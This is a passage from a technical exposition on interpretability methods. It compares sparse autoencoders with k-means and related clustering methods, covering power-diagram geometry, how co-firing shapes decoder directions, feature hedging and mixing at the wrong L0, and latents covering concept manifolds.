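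If the activations are not centred, the constraint in an archetypal autoencoder can exclude true feature directions. If they are centred, it excludes no directions within the span of the centroids, but it also no longer rules out directions unrelated to the data, and ruling these out is one reason Fel and colleagues give for using it. Brzozowski and Chung centred their activations, so explained variance on Pythia-160m probably fell from 93.7% to 75.8% because the constrained autoencoder is harder to train. Directions far from any centroid may be reachable only as very short vectors, which need large codes.

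In one of two experiments that bear on the objection, Fel and colleagues compared decoder directions with the directions an image classifier uses for its classes, taking the best match for each class. With 32,000 latents on the ConvNeXt model, the average match was 0.17 for TopK, 0.40 for strict averages of centroids and 0.56 for the relaxed version with δ = 1. Moving outside the averages therefore brought the decoder closer to directions the model uses. With 512 latents, however, the strict version scored 0.22 and the relaxed version 0.12.

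The other experiment used collages of four objects, so no object appeared alone. Fel and colleagues gave each autoencoder as many latents as there were objects, then tested whether any latent's activation indicated whether a given object was present. On DINOv2, strict archetypal autoencoders reached 95% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK and 77% for k-means. Each collage contained four of 9 to 20 possible objects, so always answering "absent" would be right 56–80% of the time. The result shows that such latents can detect objects that never occur alone, but the test did not check whether their decoder directions matched the objects.

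A dictionary of stored activations cannot isolate a feature by averaging. In the example with pairs, every entry would contain two features, even after centring. Matching pursuit could still express one feature by adding and subtracting entries, but no single latent would represent it.

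## A sparse autoencoder with one active latent

A top-1 SAE keeps only the largest latent activation for each input, so each code has one nonzero entry, as in orthogonal semi-NMF. The encoder determines both which latent is active and how large its activation is.

Let wₖ be the encoder weights of latent k, which form row k of E. Before the ReLU and the selection of the largest latent, the encoder computes a value for each latent, its pre-activation:

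aₖ(x) = wₖᵀx + βₖ.

The total bias βₖ is the latent's encoder bias plus the constant −wₖᵀb, which comes from subtracting b from x. If latent k has the largest pre-activation, the output is b + max(0, aₖ(x)) fₖ.

### Selecting the nearest centre

The squared distance from x to wₖ is ‖x‖² − 2wₖᵀx + ‖wₖ‖². Using this to replace wₖᵀx in the pre-activation gives

aₖ(x) = ½‖x‖² − ½(‖x − wₖ‖² − αₖ), with αₖ = ‖wₖ‖² + 2βₖ.

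The term ½‖x‖² is the same for every latent, so the encoder selects the latent with the smallest ‖x − wₖ‖² − αₖ. This is a nearest-centre rule in which the offset αₖ reduces the squared distance to centre wₖ.

The resulting division of space is a power diagram. If all the offsets are equal, it is the Voronoi diagram that k-means uses. Raising one offset enlarges that latent's region and shrinks its neighbours' regions. The boundaries stay flat because the pre-activations of latents k and l are equal on the hyperplane (wₖ − wₗ)ᵀx = βₗ − βₖ, which is perpendicular to the line between the two centres.

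Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Geometry of Deep Networks* that selecting the largest of several such linear functions with biases always produces a power diagram. Budd and colleagues extend this result to TopK autoencoders with any number of active latents (Theorem 2.3). They also prove a converse, which for one active latent means that every power diagram has an encoder that produces it. A top-1 SAE can therefore produce the regions of any k-means solution.

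However, the word "centre" can be misleading, because a centre may lie outside its own region, as Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*. Suppose the data are single numbers and two latents have weights 1 and 2 and no bias. The latent with weight 2 has the larger pre-activation for every positive input, so the other latent's region is the negative numbers, even though its centre is at 1.

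The centres are not unique either. Adding the same vector to every wₖ changes all of an input's pre-activations by the same amount, so the regions stay the same. A latent's encoder weights therefore need not resemble the average of the inputs that activate it, even when the regions are exactly those of k-means.

### Settings for k-means and for direction

To reproduce the k-means assignment for centroids μ₁, …, μ_K, we can set

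wₖ = μₖ and βₖ = −½‖μₖ‖².

All the offsets are then zero, so the encoder selects the nearest centroid. In *From Hard to Soft*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) state this equivalence for units of ordinary deep networks and also interpret other choices of bias. Suppose the data come from Gaussian clusters with centres wₖ and variance 1 in every direction, and the share of the data in cluster k is proportional to exp(αₖ/2). The largest pre-activation then identifies the most probable cluster. K-means, with all offsets at zero, treats all clusters as equally common. Raising one offset from zero to 2 amounts to assuming that its cluster is about 2.7 times as common as each of the others.

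If every wₖ has length one and every βₖ is zero, the pre-activation is ‖x‖ cos θₖ, where θₖ is the angle between x and wₖ, so the encoder assigns points by direction. Since all the offsets equal 1, the regions also form a Voronoi diagram with its centres on the unit sphere. Assignment by distance and by direction agree whenever the centres have equal lengths.

### From a point to a ray

In a top-1 SAE, the activation varies within a region, so the region's outputs lie along a ray from b in the direction fₖ rather than at a single centroid.

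In the six-point example, the centroids are (3, −2) and (−2, 2), so the k-means settings give biases of −6.5 and −4. With these settings, the encoder assigns every point to the correct cluster. The three points in cluster B all have an activation of 4, but (2, −1), (4, −1) and (3, −4) in cluster A have activations of 1.5, 7.5 and 10.5. In k-means, all six of these code entries would be 1.

This variation does not necessarily improve the reconstruction. With b = 0 and fₖ = 2μₖ/‖μₖ‖², an input at the centroid produces the centroid as output. If we move the input by δ in the direction of μₖ, the output moves by 2δ and overshoots by δ. K-means falls short by the same distance, so the total error for the six points is 12 with either method. Refitting the decoder directions by least squares lowers the autoencoder's error to 10.93.

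An encoder with wₖ = fₖ, where each fₖ has length one, and no biases does better. It applies the assignment rule and weights of orthogonal semi-NMF to x − b. These give the best one-entry code, so no other encoder with one active latent can achieve a lower error for the same decoder. The lowest top-1 SAE error therefore equals the lowest orthogonal semi-NMF error on the data with b subtracted, which is 8.68 for the six points with b = 0.

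For any fixed b, the lowest errors satisfy

top-1 SAE = orthogonal semi-NMF ≤ k-means.

The best top-1 SAE is thus a form of clustering by direction, while other encoder settings can reproduce the k-means regions.

If fₖ has length one and points from b towards the centroid, and every activation fₖᵀ(x − b) in the cluster is positive, the ray's error is lower than the cluster's k-means error by nₖ times the variance of the activations. In cluster A the activations are 2.22, 3.88 and 4.71, with a variance of 1.08, so the error falls from 8 to 4.77, close to the 4.68 of the best direction. In cluster B the activations are all equal, so the ray has no advantage. A latent with nearly constant activation therefore reconstructs its inputs much as a centroid would.

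### The decoder bias and normalized inputs

Since every ray starts at b, the position of b affects both the clusters and the error. Moving b from the origin to (3, 7) in the six-point example can reduce the error from 8.68 to 2. One ray then runs straight down through cluster A, and the other passes through all three points of cluster B. This works because two lines in a plane usually cross, so we can put b where they cross. With more clusters or more dimensions, the lines that best fit the clusters usually have no point in common.

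Moving b far away can instead make the method behave like k-means. If the six points lie on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space and b is very far above it, the rays are all almost perpendicular to the sheet, and each meets it at a single point. Angles between rays are then nearly proportional to distances on the sheet, and the lowest error approaches the k-means error of 12. This requires a direction in which the data do not vary. Gao and colleagues create one when they subtract the average of each activation's entries, but training is unlikely to move b far along it, because other positions of b allow an error at least as low.

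The TopK encoder subtracts b from the input x but has no separate bias for each latent. With one active latent, the inputs that activate a given latent therefore form a cone with its tip at b, because multiplying x − b by a positive number changes the activation but not which latent is active. The regions that k-means assigns to its clusters do not generally have this shape.

Scaling inputs to length one also reduces the difference from k-means. If b = 0 and wₖ and fₖ are the same unit vector, the activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and fₖ. For inputs within 20° of fₖ, it ranges only from 0.94 to 1, so the outputs are almost a single point. If b is not zero, the vectors x − b vary in length, so the activations can vary more.

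### The best piecewise autoencoder

A top-1 SAE applies a different linear map with a bias in each region. Theorem 2.6 of Budd and colleagues describes the best autoencoder of this general kind, which can use any number of dimensions in each region and need not share anything between regions. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty of λ for each dimension used for each point.

The best output is the region's mean plus the projection of x's deviation from that mean onto the leading eigenvectors of the region's covariance matrix. The autoencoder thus divides the data into clusters and applies PCA within each one, keeping only the eigenvectors along which the variance is greater than λ. If no region has such an eigenvector, the method is ordinary k-means.

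With one component per region, local PCA fits a line through each region's mean, in whatever direction is best. The rays of a top-1 SAE must all start at b. For the six points, keeping the k-means clusters, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Representation of a cluster | Error |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | a point | 12 |
| Top-1 SAE, b at the origin | a ray from the origin | 8.68 |
| Top-1 SAE, b at (3, 7) | a ray from (3, 7) | 2 |
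| Local PCA, one component | a line through the centroid | 2 |

Budd and colleagues explain that sparse autoencoders lose some accuracy because regions share decoder directions. In return, a latent can keep the same meaning across regions, whereas the codes of local PCA mean something different in each one. With one active latent, regions share no decoder directions, so the loss of accuracy comes from the shared starting point b and from using the same pre-activations to select and scale the latents.

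Budd and colleagues illustrated the theorem on 100 points in the plane, with 40 along a horizontal line, 30 in a square and 30 along a diagonal. TopK autoencoders with one or three active latents had a lower error than k-means with three centroids, but a higher error than local PCA with one component in each of the three k-means regions. They report that this agrees with the theory.

The comparison is uneven because the autoencoders had 80 latents, and k-means with 80 centroids could have given most of the points their own centroid. The theorem also does not imply that 80 rays will do worse than three lines. If 80 rays spread out evenly from the origin, every point in the plane is within 2.25° of one, which for these data would give an average squared error below about 0.003. If k-means recovers the three groups and the points fill the square evenly, the square alone contributes about 0.016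 to the average error of local PCA. The autoencoder's higher error therefore probably comes from imperfect training rather than a limit of the design.

### Training with few active latents

Budd and colleagues also propose a training method that resembles Lloyd's algorithm. It alternates between updating the encoder by gradient descent and computing the best decoder for the current codes by least squares. On images of handwritten digits, it reached a lower test error than ordinary gradient descent, especially with little training data. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, it also did better with ReLU. But with TopK and few active latents, its test error grew rapidly, and even with 320 or 640 active latents it did worse than gradient descent. These results give little reason to expect the method to work for a top-1 SAE on a language model.

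Gradient descent can leave some latents untrained when few are active, because an input changes only the latents that the encoder selects for it. Makhzani and Frey (2013), who introduced this type of autoencoder in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, observed that training initially assigned hidden units to groups of inputs, much as k-means does. Units not assigned to a group then stopped learning, like empty clusters in Lloyd's algorithm. To avoid this, Makhzani and Frey started with 100 active units per input and gradually reduced the number to 15 over the first half of training.

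Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents became inactive without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder, partly by adding a loss term that trains inactive latents to reconstruct the remaining error. They also set each latent's initial encoder weights equal to its decoder direction, which is the best encoder when only one latent is active.

### ReLU and JumpReLU

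In a ReLU autoencoder, latent k is active when its pre-activation is positive, regardless of the other latents. A JumpReLU autoencoder instead uses a positive threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. In both designs, each latent is active on one side of a hyperplane. These half-spaces can overlap or leave gaps, so an input may activate many latents or none.

With the k-means settings, a ReLU latent is active whenever the input is closer to its centroid than to the origin. Balestriero and Baraniuk therefore describe a single ReLU unit as k-means with two centres, one of them at the origin. In the six-point example, each point activates only the latent for its own cluster. But if two centroids are at (3, 0) and (4, 0), the input (4, 0) gives pre-activations of 7.5 and 8, so both latents are active. To obtain the k-means assignment, the encoder must keep only the largest pre-activation.

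Balestriero and colleagues proved that a layer of K ReLU latents also produces a power diagram. However, this diagram has a region for each possible combination of active latents, up to 2^K in total, and the centre of each region is the sum of the active latents' encoder weights. A power diagram is therefore not evidence that individual latents represent clusters.

### What each design assumes about the data

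Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that an autoencoder can isolate a concept only if the concept's activations fit the region where a latent can be active. ReLU and JumpReLU latents can isolate a concept if a hyperplane separates it from the others. TopK latents can isolate concepts that lie in different directions from b, but TopK fixes the number of active latents, which suits concepts that all vary in the same number of dimensions.

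Hindupur and colleagues tested the assumption about separation with six clusters in the plane, spaced 60° apart and at alternating distances of 1 and 3 from the origin. No straight line can separate an inner cluster from all the others, because it lies slightly closer to the origin than the line joining its two outer neighbours. They scored each latent with F1, which is 1 only if the latent is active on every point of a cluster and on no other points. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on outer clusters but below 0.5 on inner ones. TopK latents did only moderately well on both kinds of cluster.

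The TopK autoencoders in this test had between 4 and 64 active latents, so the result doesn't apply to a top-1 SAE. A top-1 SAE with one latent pointing at each of the six clusters would correctly assign over 99.9% of the points in each inner cluster.

In another test, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when it had more active latents than the cluster had dimensions. A top-1 SAE can follow only one dimension per latent, so it would have to split each cluster among many latents to reconstruct it well.

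Hindupur and colleagues then designed an autoencoder, SpaDE, that activates latents according to distance. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and the encoder turns the squared distances to all the prototypes into nonnegative weights that sum to 1. A second latent becomes active only if its squared distance is within 1/λ of the smallest, where λ is now a learned scale. When only one latent is active, its weight is 1, so the code is one-hot and the output is a single stored vector, as in k-means. Unlike a top-1 SAE, SpaDE therefore includes the k-means autoencoder as an exact special case.

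SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. They also scored 1 for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for several of ten image classes in DINOv2. These tests favour a method based on distance, because every input belongs to exactly one cluster, part of speech or image class. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. The results therefore do not show that SpaDE is better at separating concepts that occur together.

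A later paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), draws the same contrast between concepts as directions and concepts as points. If concepts are directions, the weights can be any nonnegative numbers, so the possible outputs form a cone. Treating concepts as points also requires the weights to sum to 1, which makes every output a weighted average of the stored vectors.

### Earlier methods with one active basis vector

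Engineers compressed signals by similar methods long before sparse autoencoders. Vector quantization replaces each signal with the nearest entry in a codebook, which k-means can construct. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) describes vector quantization as an extreme case of dictionary learning, the search for basis vectors that allow sparse codes. The codes in vector quantization are one-hot. The algorithm in *Minimalistic Unsupervised Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (2022) becomes spherical k-means if it also scales every codebook entry to length one.

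Gain-shape vector quantization stores a signal's length and direction separately. It selects the basis vector whose inner product with the signal is largest in absolute value and uses that inner product as the weight (*Dictionary Learning for Robotic Grasp Recognition and Detection*, 2016). A top-1 SAE with b = 0 and unit-length vectors wₖ = fₖ does the same, except that it selects the largest positive inner product. Gain-shape quantization can therefore represent two opposite directions with one basis vector, while the autoencoder needs two.

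K-SVD, a dictionary-learning algorithm from the mid-2000s, extends the alternating steps of k-means to codes with several nonzero entries. It updates each basis vector with an SVD. *Dictionary learning of sound speed profiles* (2016) identifies gain-shape quantization as the case with one nonzero entry per code. In that case, the SVD gives the leading singular vector of the cluster, the same update that Pompili and colleagues use for orthogonal NMF.

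Around 2011, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng used k-means to build features for image classification, with results that matched the best methods of the time. *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding* (2012) gives their formula. Feature k is the average distance from the input to all the centroids minus its distance to centroid k, or zero if this difference is negative. If we use squared distances and scale the centroids to length one, the feature becomes

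max(0, 2(μₖ − μ̄)ᵀx),

where μ̄ is the average of the centroids. This is a ReLU latent whose encoder weights come directly from k-means. An input activates every feature whose centroid is closer than average, so these codes usually have several nonzero entries even though the basis vectors are centroids.

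## Several active latents: when a latent stops being a centroid

A top-1 sparse autoencoder (SAE) sorts inputs into separate groups, with one decoder direction for each group. Most SAEs for language models activate dozens of latents per input, so the groups overlap. The decoder reconstructs each input by adding contributions from all its active latents, so a decoder direction need not resemble the average of the inputs that activate its latent.

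### The best decoder for fixed codes

Suppose an encoder has already produced the codes G, and b is fixed. The decoder with the smallest squared error comes from the same least-squares formula as in semi-NMF. If Y is the data with b subtracted from every column,

F = YG(GᵀG)⁻¹.

Papers on autoencoders often arrange the codes as a matrix Z = Gᵀ, with one column per input, so the formula becomes YZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) gives it as the update step of an older dictionary-learning algorithm, the method of optimal directions. The formula is no longer exact if the decoder directions must have length one. *Simultaneous Codeword Optimization (SimCO) for Dictionary Update and Learning* (2011) states that nobody had found a closed-form solution for that case.

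Let M = GᵀG. Its entry Mₖₗ is the sum of gᵢₖgᵢₗ over all inputs, so it is positive only if latents k and l are both active on some input. Researchers say that an active latent fires, so we can call this co-firing. Multiplying the formula for F by M and reading off column k gives

Σᵢ gᵢₖ(xᵢ − b) / Mₖₖ = fₖ + Σ_{l≠k} (Mₖₗ / Mₖₖ) fₗ.

If all activations are 0 or 1, the left-hand side is the mean of the inputs on which latent k fires, measured from b. With other activations, it is a weighted mean, up to scale.

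If latent k never fires with another latent, as in one-entry codes, the sum on the right is zero and fₖ equals this mean. Otherwise the mean also contains the decoder directions of the latents that fire with k. Suppose activations are 0 or 1, and a latent for religious subjects fires on 30% of the inputs that activate a latent for Arabic text. The mean of the Arabic inputs then contains 0.3 times the religion direction, while the Arabic latent's decoder direction does not include it.

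Moving the sum to the other side shows that, in general, fₖ is the weighted mean of what is left of each input after subtracting b and the contributions of the other active latents.

### Measuring co-firing

L0 alone does not determine whether latents are centroids. Suppose one latent has the same activation on every input, and each input also activates one other latent. The constant latent only shifts the origin, as b does, and the others still divide the inputs into clusters. Another autoencoder with an L0 of 2 might combine its latents freely in pairs. Even an average L0 of 1 allows latents to fire together, because half the inputs could activate two latents and the other half none.

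The off-diagonal entries of GᵀG measure co-firing directly. Dividing by the sizes of the two columns gives

Mₖₗ / √(MₖₖMₗₗ),

which is the cosine between columns of G that Ding and colleagues reported for semi-NMF. It is 0 if the two latents never fire together and 1 if they always do so in the same proportion.

The average cosine over all pairs can be small even when latents often fire together. If 32,768 latents fire independently and equally often, with activations of 0 or 1 and an L0 of 100, the average cosine is only 0.003, yet an input that activates one latent also activates about 100 others on average. Adding up Mₖₗ/Mₖₖ over all the partners of one latent, or looking at its strongest partners, is more informative.

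Independent co-firing is easy to correct for. The other latents then contribute the same amount on average whether or not latent k fires, so their contribution cancels if we subtract the mean of the inputs on which k is inactive. For activations of 0 or 1, and with b fitted along with F, there are three cases:

| How often latent k fires with the others | Its best decoder direction |
|---|---|
| Never | the mean of its inputs, measured from b |
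| As often as chance predicts | the mean of its inputs minus the mean of all other inputs |
| More or less often than chance predicts | this difference, corrected for the directions of the other latents |

When latents fire together by chance, each latent's direction is a difference between two means. The groups of inputs averaged to get these means overlap, so no single clustering of the inputs would produce all of the means.

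We therefore also need to know whether two latents fire together more often than chance. The phi coefficient measures this, and is the correlation between two latents when their activations are recorded as 0 or 1. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) applied it and several other measures of co-occurrence to sparse autoencoders, and found that latents with similar decoder directions tended to have higher phi coefficients. The pattern was clearer in layer 12 of the model than in layer 0.

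In a BatchTopK autoencoder, whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. Before counting, *MetaSAEs* (2026) therefore sets a fixed threshold for each latent, chosen on 5 million tokens to match the latent's usual firing rate.

### Two features and one active latent

If an autoencoder may use fewer latents than an input has features, training can push the decoder directions towards cluster means. Suppose there are two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are equally common. With b at the origin, the total squared errors over the three inputs are:

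| Latents | Most active at once | Decoder directions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | (0.85, 0.53), (0, 1) | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) | 0 |

When both latents can be active on the same input, each is active on two inputs, one of which they share, so the cosine between the columns of G is ½. The mean of the inputs that activate the first latent is (1, 0.5), which is that latent's direction plus half of the other's.

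When only one latent can be active, a single latent has to reconstruct the input (1, 1). If the latents' directions stay at the true features, the output misses half of this input, giving a squared error of 1. The error is lower if one latent's direction is fitted to both (1, 0) and (1, 1). The best direction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the remaining error is the smaller eigenvalue, (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.38. This direction lies 31.7° above the horizontal, close to the mean of the two inputs at 26.6°, so the latent now represents a cluster of inputs instead of a feature.

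How far the direction turns depends on how often the features occur together. If (1, 0) has probability P₁ and (1, 1) has probability P₁₂, the direction turns by an angle θ that satisfies tan 2θ = 2P₁₂/P₁. When (1, 1) is a tenth as common as (1, 0), the angle is only 5.7°.

The bias matters in an example this small. If b is (1, −1), one ray from b passes through both (1, 0) and (1, 1), and another passes through (0, 1), so two latents can reproduce all three points with only one active at a time. The first latent points exactly along feature 2, but it also fires on (1, 0), which does not contain feature 2. A decoder direction can therefore match a feature even when the latent is a poor detector of it.

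With three latents and b at the origin, the third latent represents the combination. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) mentions a similar case from earlier work, where an autoencoder might learn a latent for "red triangle" in addition to latents for "red" and "triangle". This lowers L0 because a red triangle then activates one latent instead of two.

The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. If each of m features is either present or absent and every combination occurs, there are 2ᵐ − 1 nonzero inputs, all in different directions. With b at the origin and only one active latent per input, exact reconstruction needs a separate latent for each of these inputs, which means 1,023 latents for ten features and more than a million for twenty. If all the latents can be active at once, m latents are enough.

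Intermediate limits on the number of nonzero weights per code allow a mixture of the two. For twenty features and at most four nonzero weights, we can divide the features into four groups of five and store the 31 nonempty combinations within each group, which takes 124 basis vectors. Each vector represents one combination within its group, and a code adds vectors from different groups. A TopK encoder might fail to find these codes, because it could select two latents from the same group. If the features also vary in size, one latent per combination is not enough when only one can be active at a time, since (1, 2) and (2, 1) lie in different directions.

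### Autoencoders with the wrong L0

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this effect on artificial data with known features. They call the average number of features present in an input the true L0.

Their smaller model had five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, each present 40% of the time, so its true L0 was 2. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then started training from this correct solution with L0 set to 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it fixes only the average. The latent for each of the four mutually uncorrelated features acquired a positive component of the feature they all correlated with, but no component of the other three.

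When the correlations were negative, the latents acquired a negative component instead. Without correlation, the latents did not mix. Mixing increased as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features.

The larger model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11:

| L0 of the autoencoder | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | every latent mixes features, especially the latents for common features |
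| 11 | the latents match the true features |
| 18 | some latents mix features, but many are still correct |

At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder with the true features as its decoder directions. Researchers often compare designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and the trained autoencoder would look better on such a plot even though its decoder directions are incorrect.

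Whether L0 rises or falls during training also matters. The autoencoder still learned the correct features when L0 fell gradually from 20 to 11, but many latents remained wrong when it rose from 2 to 11. Lowering L0 during training, as Makhzani and Frey did, is therefore safer than raising it, provided it does not fall too far.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general result for autoencoders without biases whose encoder weights equal their decoder directions. Suppose latent i is active and feature j is present, but latent j is not among those selected. Adding a small amount ε of feature j to the direction of latent i then changes the expected error at the rate

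−2 × P(A) × E[mᵢmⱼ | A],

where A is the event just described and mᵢ and mⱼ are the sizes of the two features. Both sizes are positive, so the error falls. Whenever some inputs contain more features than the autoencoder may use, the correct solution is not even a local minimum.

This theorem requires only that the features occur together, whatever their correlation, and it always predicts positive mixing. In the experiments, however, the mixing had the same sign as the correlation and disappeared when the features were uncorrelated. The theorem leaves out the bias, which probably explains the difference. The bias can add the average amount of feature j to every output, so mixing helps only if feature j is more or less common than usual when latent i is active. Correlation therefore seems to matter more than co-firing itself in making the decoder drift away from the true features.

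### Estimates for language models

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. In the artificial data, the average absolute cosine between decoder directions was lowest at the true L0.

They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Accuracy on more than 100 classification tasks, using only a few latents for each, was highest at an L0 near 200. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

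The average cosine is better for ruling out very low values of L0 than for finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma, it was almost flat over a wide range of L0. Related concepts could also have similar directions in the model itself, so even a correct decoder would have some similarity between its latents. But the average cosine agrees with the classification tasks, which makes it more likely that a low L0 harms the latents.

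The best L0 may differ between latents. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12 of Gemma, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others mixed more features. JumpReLU autoencoders did better than BatchTopK at high L0, possibly because they can learn a separate threshold for each latent.

Mixing would also affect steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to a model's activations to change its output. Steering with a mixed direction adds several concepts at once, or subtracts some. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixing contributes to the disappointing results of steering with autoencoders.

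### Too few latents

An autoencoder can also mix features because it has too few latents in total. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. They demonstrated it with a single latent and two orthogonal features, f₁ and f₂, varying how often f₂ occurred with and without f₁. We calculated the third column below from these frequencies.

| f₂ when f₁ is present | f₂ when f₁ is absent | Mean with f₁ minus mean without it | What the latent learned |
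|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | f₁ | f₁ alone |
| 20% | 0% | f₁ + 0.2f₂ | f₁ with some f₂ added |
| 20% | 10% | f₁ + 0.1f₂ | f₁ with some f₂ added, unless the L1 penalty was high |
| 10% | 20% | f₁ − 0.1f₂ | f₁ with some f₂ subtracted |

The difference between the means predicts the sign of the mixing in every row. In the second row, the f₂ component was about a quarter as large as the f₁ component, close to the ratio of 0.24 given by the eigenvector formula for a cluster's best direction. The latent therefore behaves like the representative of all inputs that contain f₁. When the features were independent, the bias included an f₂ component of 0.2, equal to the frequency of f₂, which supports the explanation above for the lack of mixing.

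Adding latents can cause another problem, feature absorption. Suppose f₂ ("New York") never occurs without f₁ ("city in the USA"). With two latents, an autoencoder can use one for f₁ alone and the other for f₁ + f₂. The general latent then stops firing on New York, because the specific latent's direction already includes f₁. An input with both features now activates one latent instead of two. Absorption removes co-firing and makes each decoder direction the mean of the inputs that activate its latent.

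Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by training autoencoders on 250 million tokens, adding 64 latents, and continuing training with and without them. If an old latent had been mixing in a feature that a new latent now represents, its decoder direction should lose that component. They measured how far the old directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the same measurement for random directions.

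In Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell steeply as the number of latents rose from 128 to 65,536, but never reached zero. In one case, a new latent fired on links to CSS files, which set the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost most of this component responded to "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used in such links.

Varying L0 between about 5 and 200 had much less effect on this measure. This is consistent with the results on low L0, because the test detects only mixing that extra latents can undo. If the limit on active latents causes the mixing, adding 64 latents may not remove it.

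*HiPACE* (2026) later reported little hedging in Pythia-160m, based on 50 latents for families of related words. The average cosine between each latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction was 0.94. However, hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, so their cosine can be high even when both contain the wrong mixture.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger artificial test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, correlations and hierarchies among the features, and a true L0 of 34. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents and used F1 to score how well each latent detected its closest feature. The best design reached about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on the correct labels. Stronger correlations improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1. All the features were linear directions, so the mixing cannot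 be due to nonlinear representations. However, there were four times as many features as latents, so some hedging was unavoidable.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also found that the share of artificial features its algorithm recovered fell sharply as their co-occurrence approached a threshold predicted by the theory.

### Curved sets of activations

So far each feature has been a single direction. Some concepts instead take a range of values, and their activations form a curve or surface, called a manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, activations for days of the week lie roughly on a circle, those for temperatures along a line, and those for years on a helix.

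An autoencoder can represent a circle in two ways. Three latents can serve as coordinates for the plane that contains the circle, usually with two active at once, or many latents can each cover a short arc, with only one active at a time.

Latents that cover arcs are close to centroids. Suppose seven latents divide a circle evenly and b is at its centre. Activations within each arc vary only between 90% and 100% of their maximum, and the latents explain about 93.5% of the variance, almost exactly as much as k-means with seven clusters.

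*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three regimes:

| Regime | Latents used for a manifold | How they fire |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | as few as its dimensions require | together |
| Shattering | many, each on its own region | almost never together |
| Dilution | many, on overlapping regions | together in some regions but not in others |

To test the effect of L0, the researchers built 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. Each input was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and an L0 between 3 and 25. At low L0, unrelated shapes shared latents, much as features did in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments. Intermediate values came closest to capture, while high values spread each shape over many redundant latents.

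Five sparse autoencoder designs were trained on Llama 3.1 8B, with L0 values from 64 to 256. For each manifold, using the latents that explained the most variance, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the manifold's number of dimensions, which indicates dilution. On the manifold of years, some latents fired for years with the same last digit, while others tracked the decade. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a latent labelled as cold weather fired at one end of the temperature line and a latent for extreme heat fired at the other. Such latents represent regions of a manifold, but they overlap, so they are not the centroids of separate clusters.

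A fixed budget of latents may encourage this division. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models training as allocating latents among features, where the error on each feature depends on its geometry and on how many latents it receives. A second latent doesn't reduce the error on a feature that is a single direction, but if the feature is a circle covered by one active latent at a time, each additional latent can reduce the error a little.

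Correlations over the whole dataset are poor at detecting latents that exclude one another. If two latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and never together, their correlation is only −0.001, which is hard to distinguish from chance. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* therefore fits a statistical model of which latents fire, with a separate term for each pair of latents that controls for all the other latents. These terms, and the probability that one latent fires given that another does, grouped latents by manifold more clearly than correlations or decoder directions did.

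Real activations usually combine several concepts. Suppose one circle represents the day of the week and another the month, and each activation is the sum of a point from each circle. An autoencoder with seven latents for days and twelve for months can approximate every combination with two active latents. The Tuesday latent then fires together with a month latent, so its direction is not the mean of the Tuesday activations. It is closer to the mean of their day component, which remains after subtracting the month latent's contribution, and it can still act as a centroid within that component.

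K-means would need 84 centroids to distinguish the same combinations, and each would contain both a day and a month. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* proves a lemma about methods that store points close to the combined data. If the two circles lie in orthogonal subspaces and every month vector has length at least δ, then every stored point within ε of the data is at least δ − ε away from the circle of days. Adding centroids represents the combinations more accurately, but no centroid will represent a day alone.

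## k-means and sparse autoencoders compared on language models

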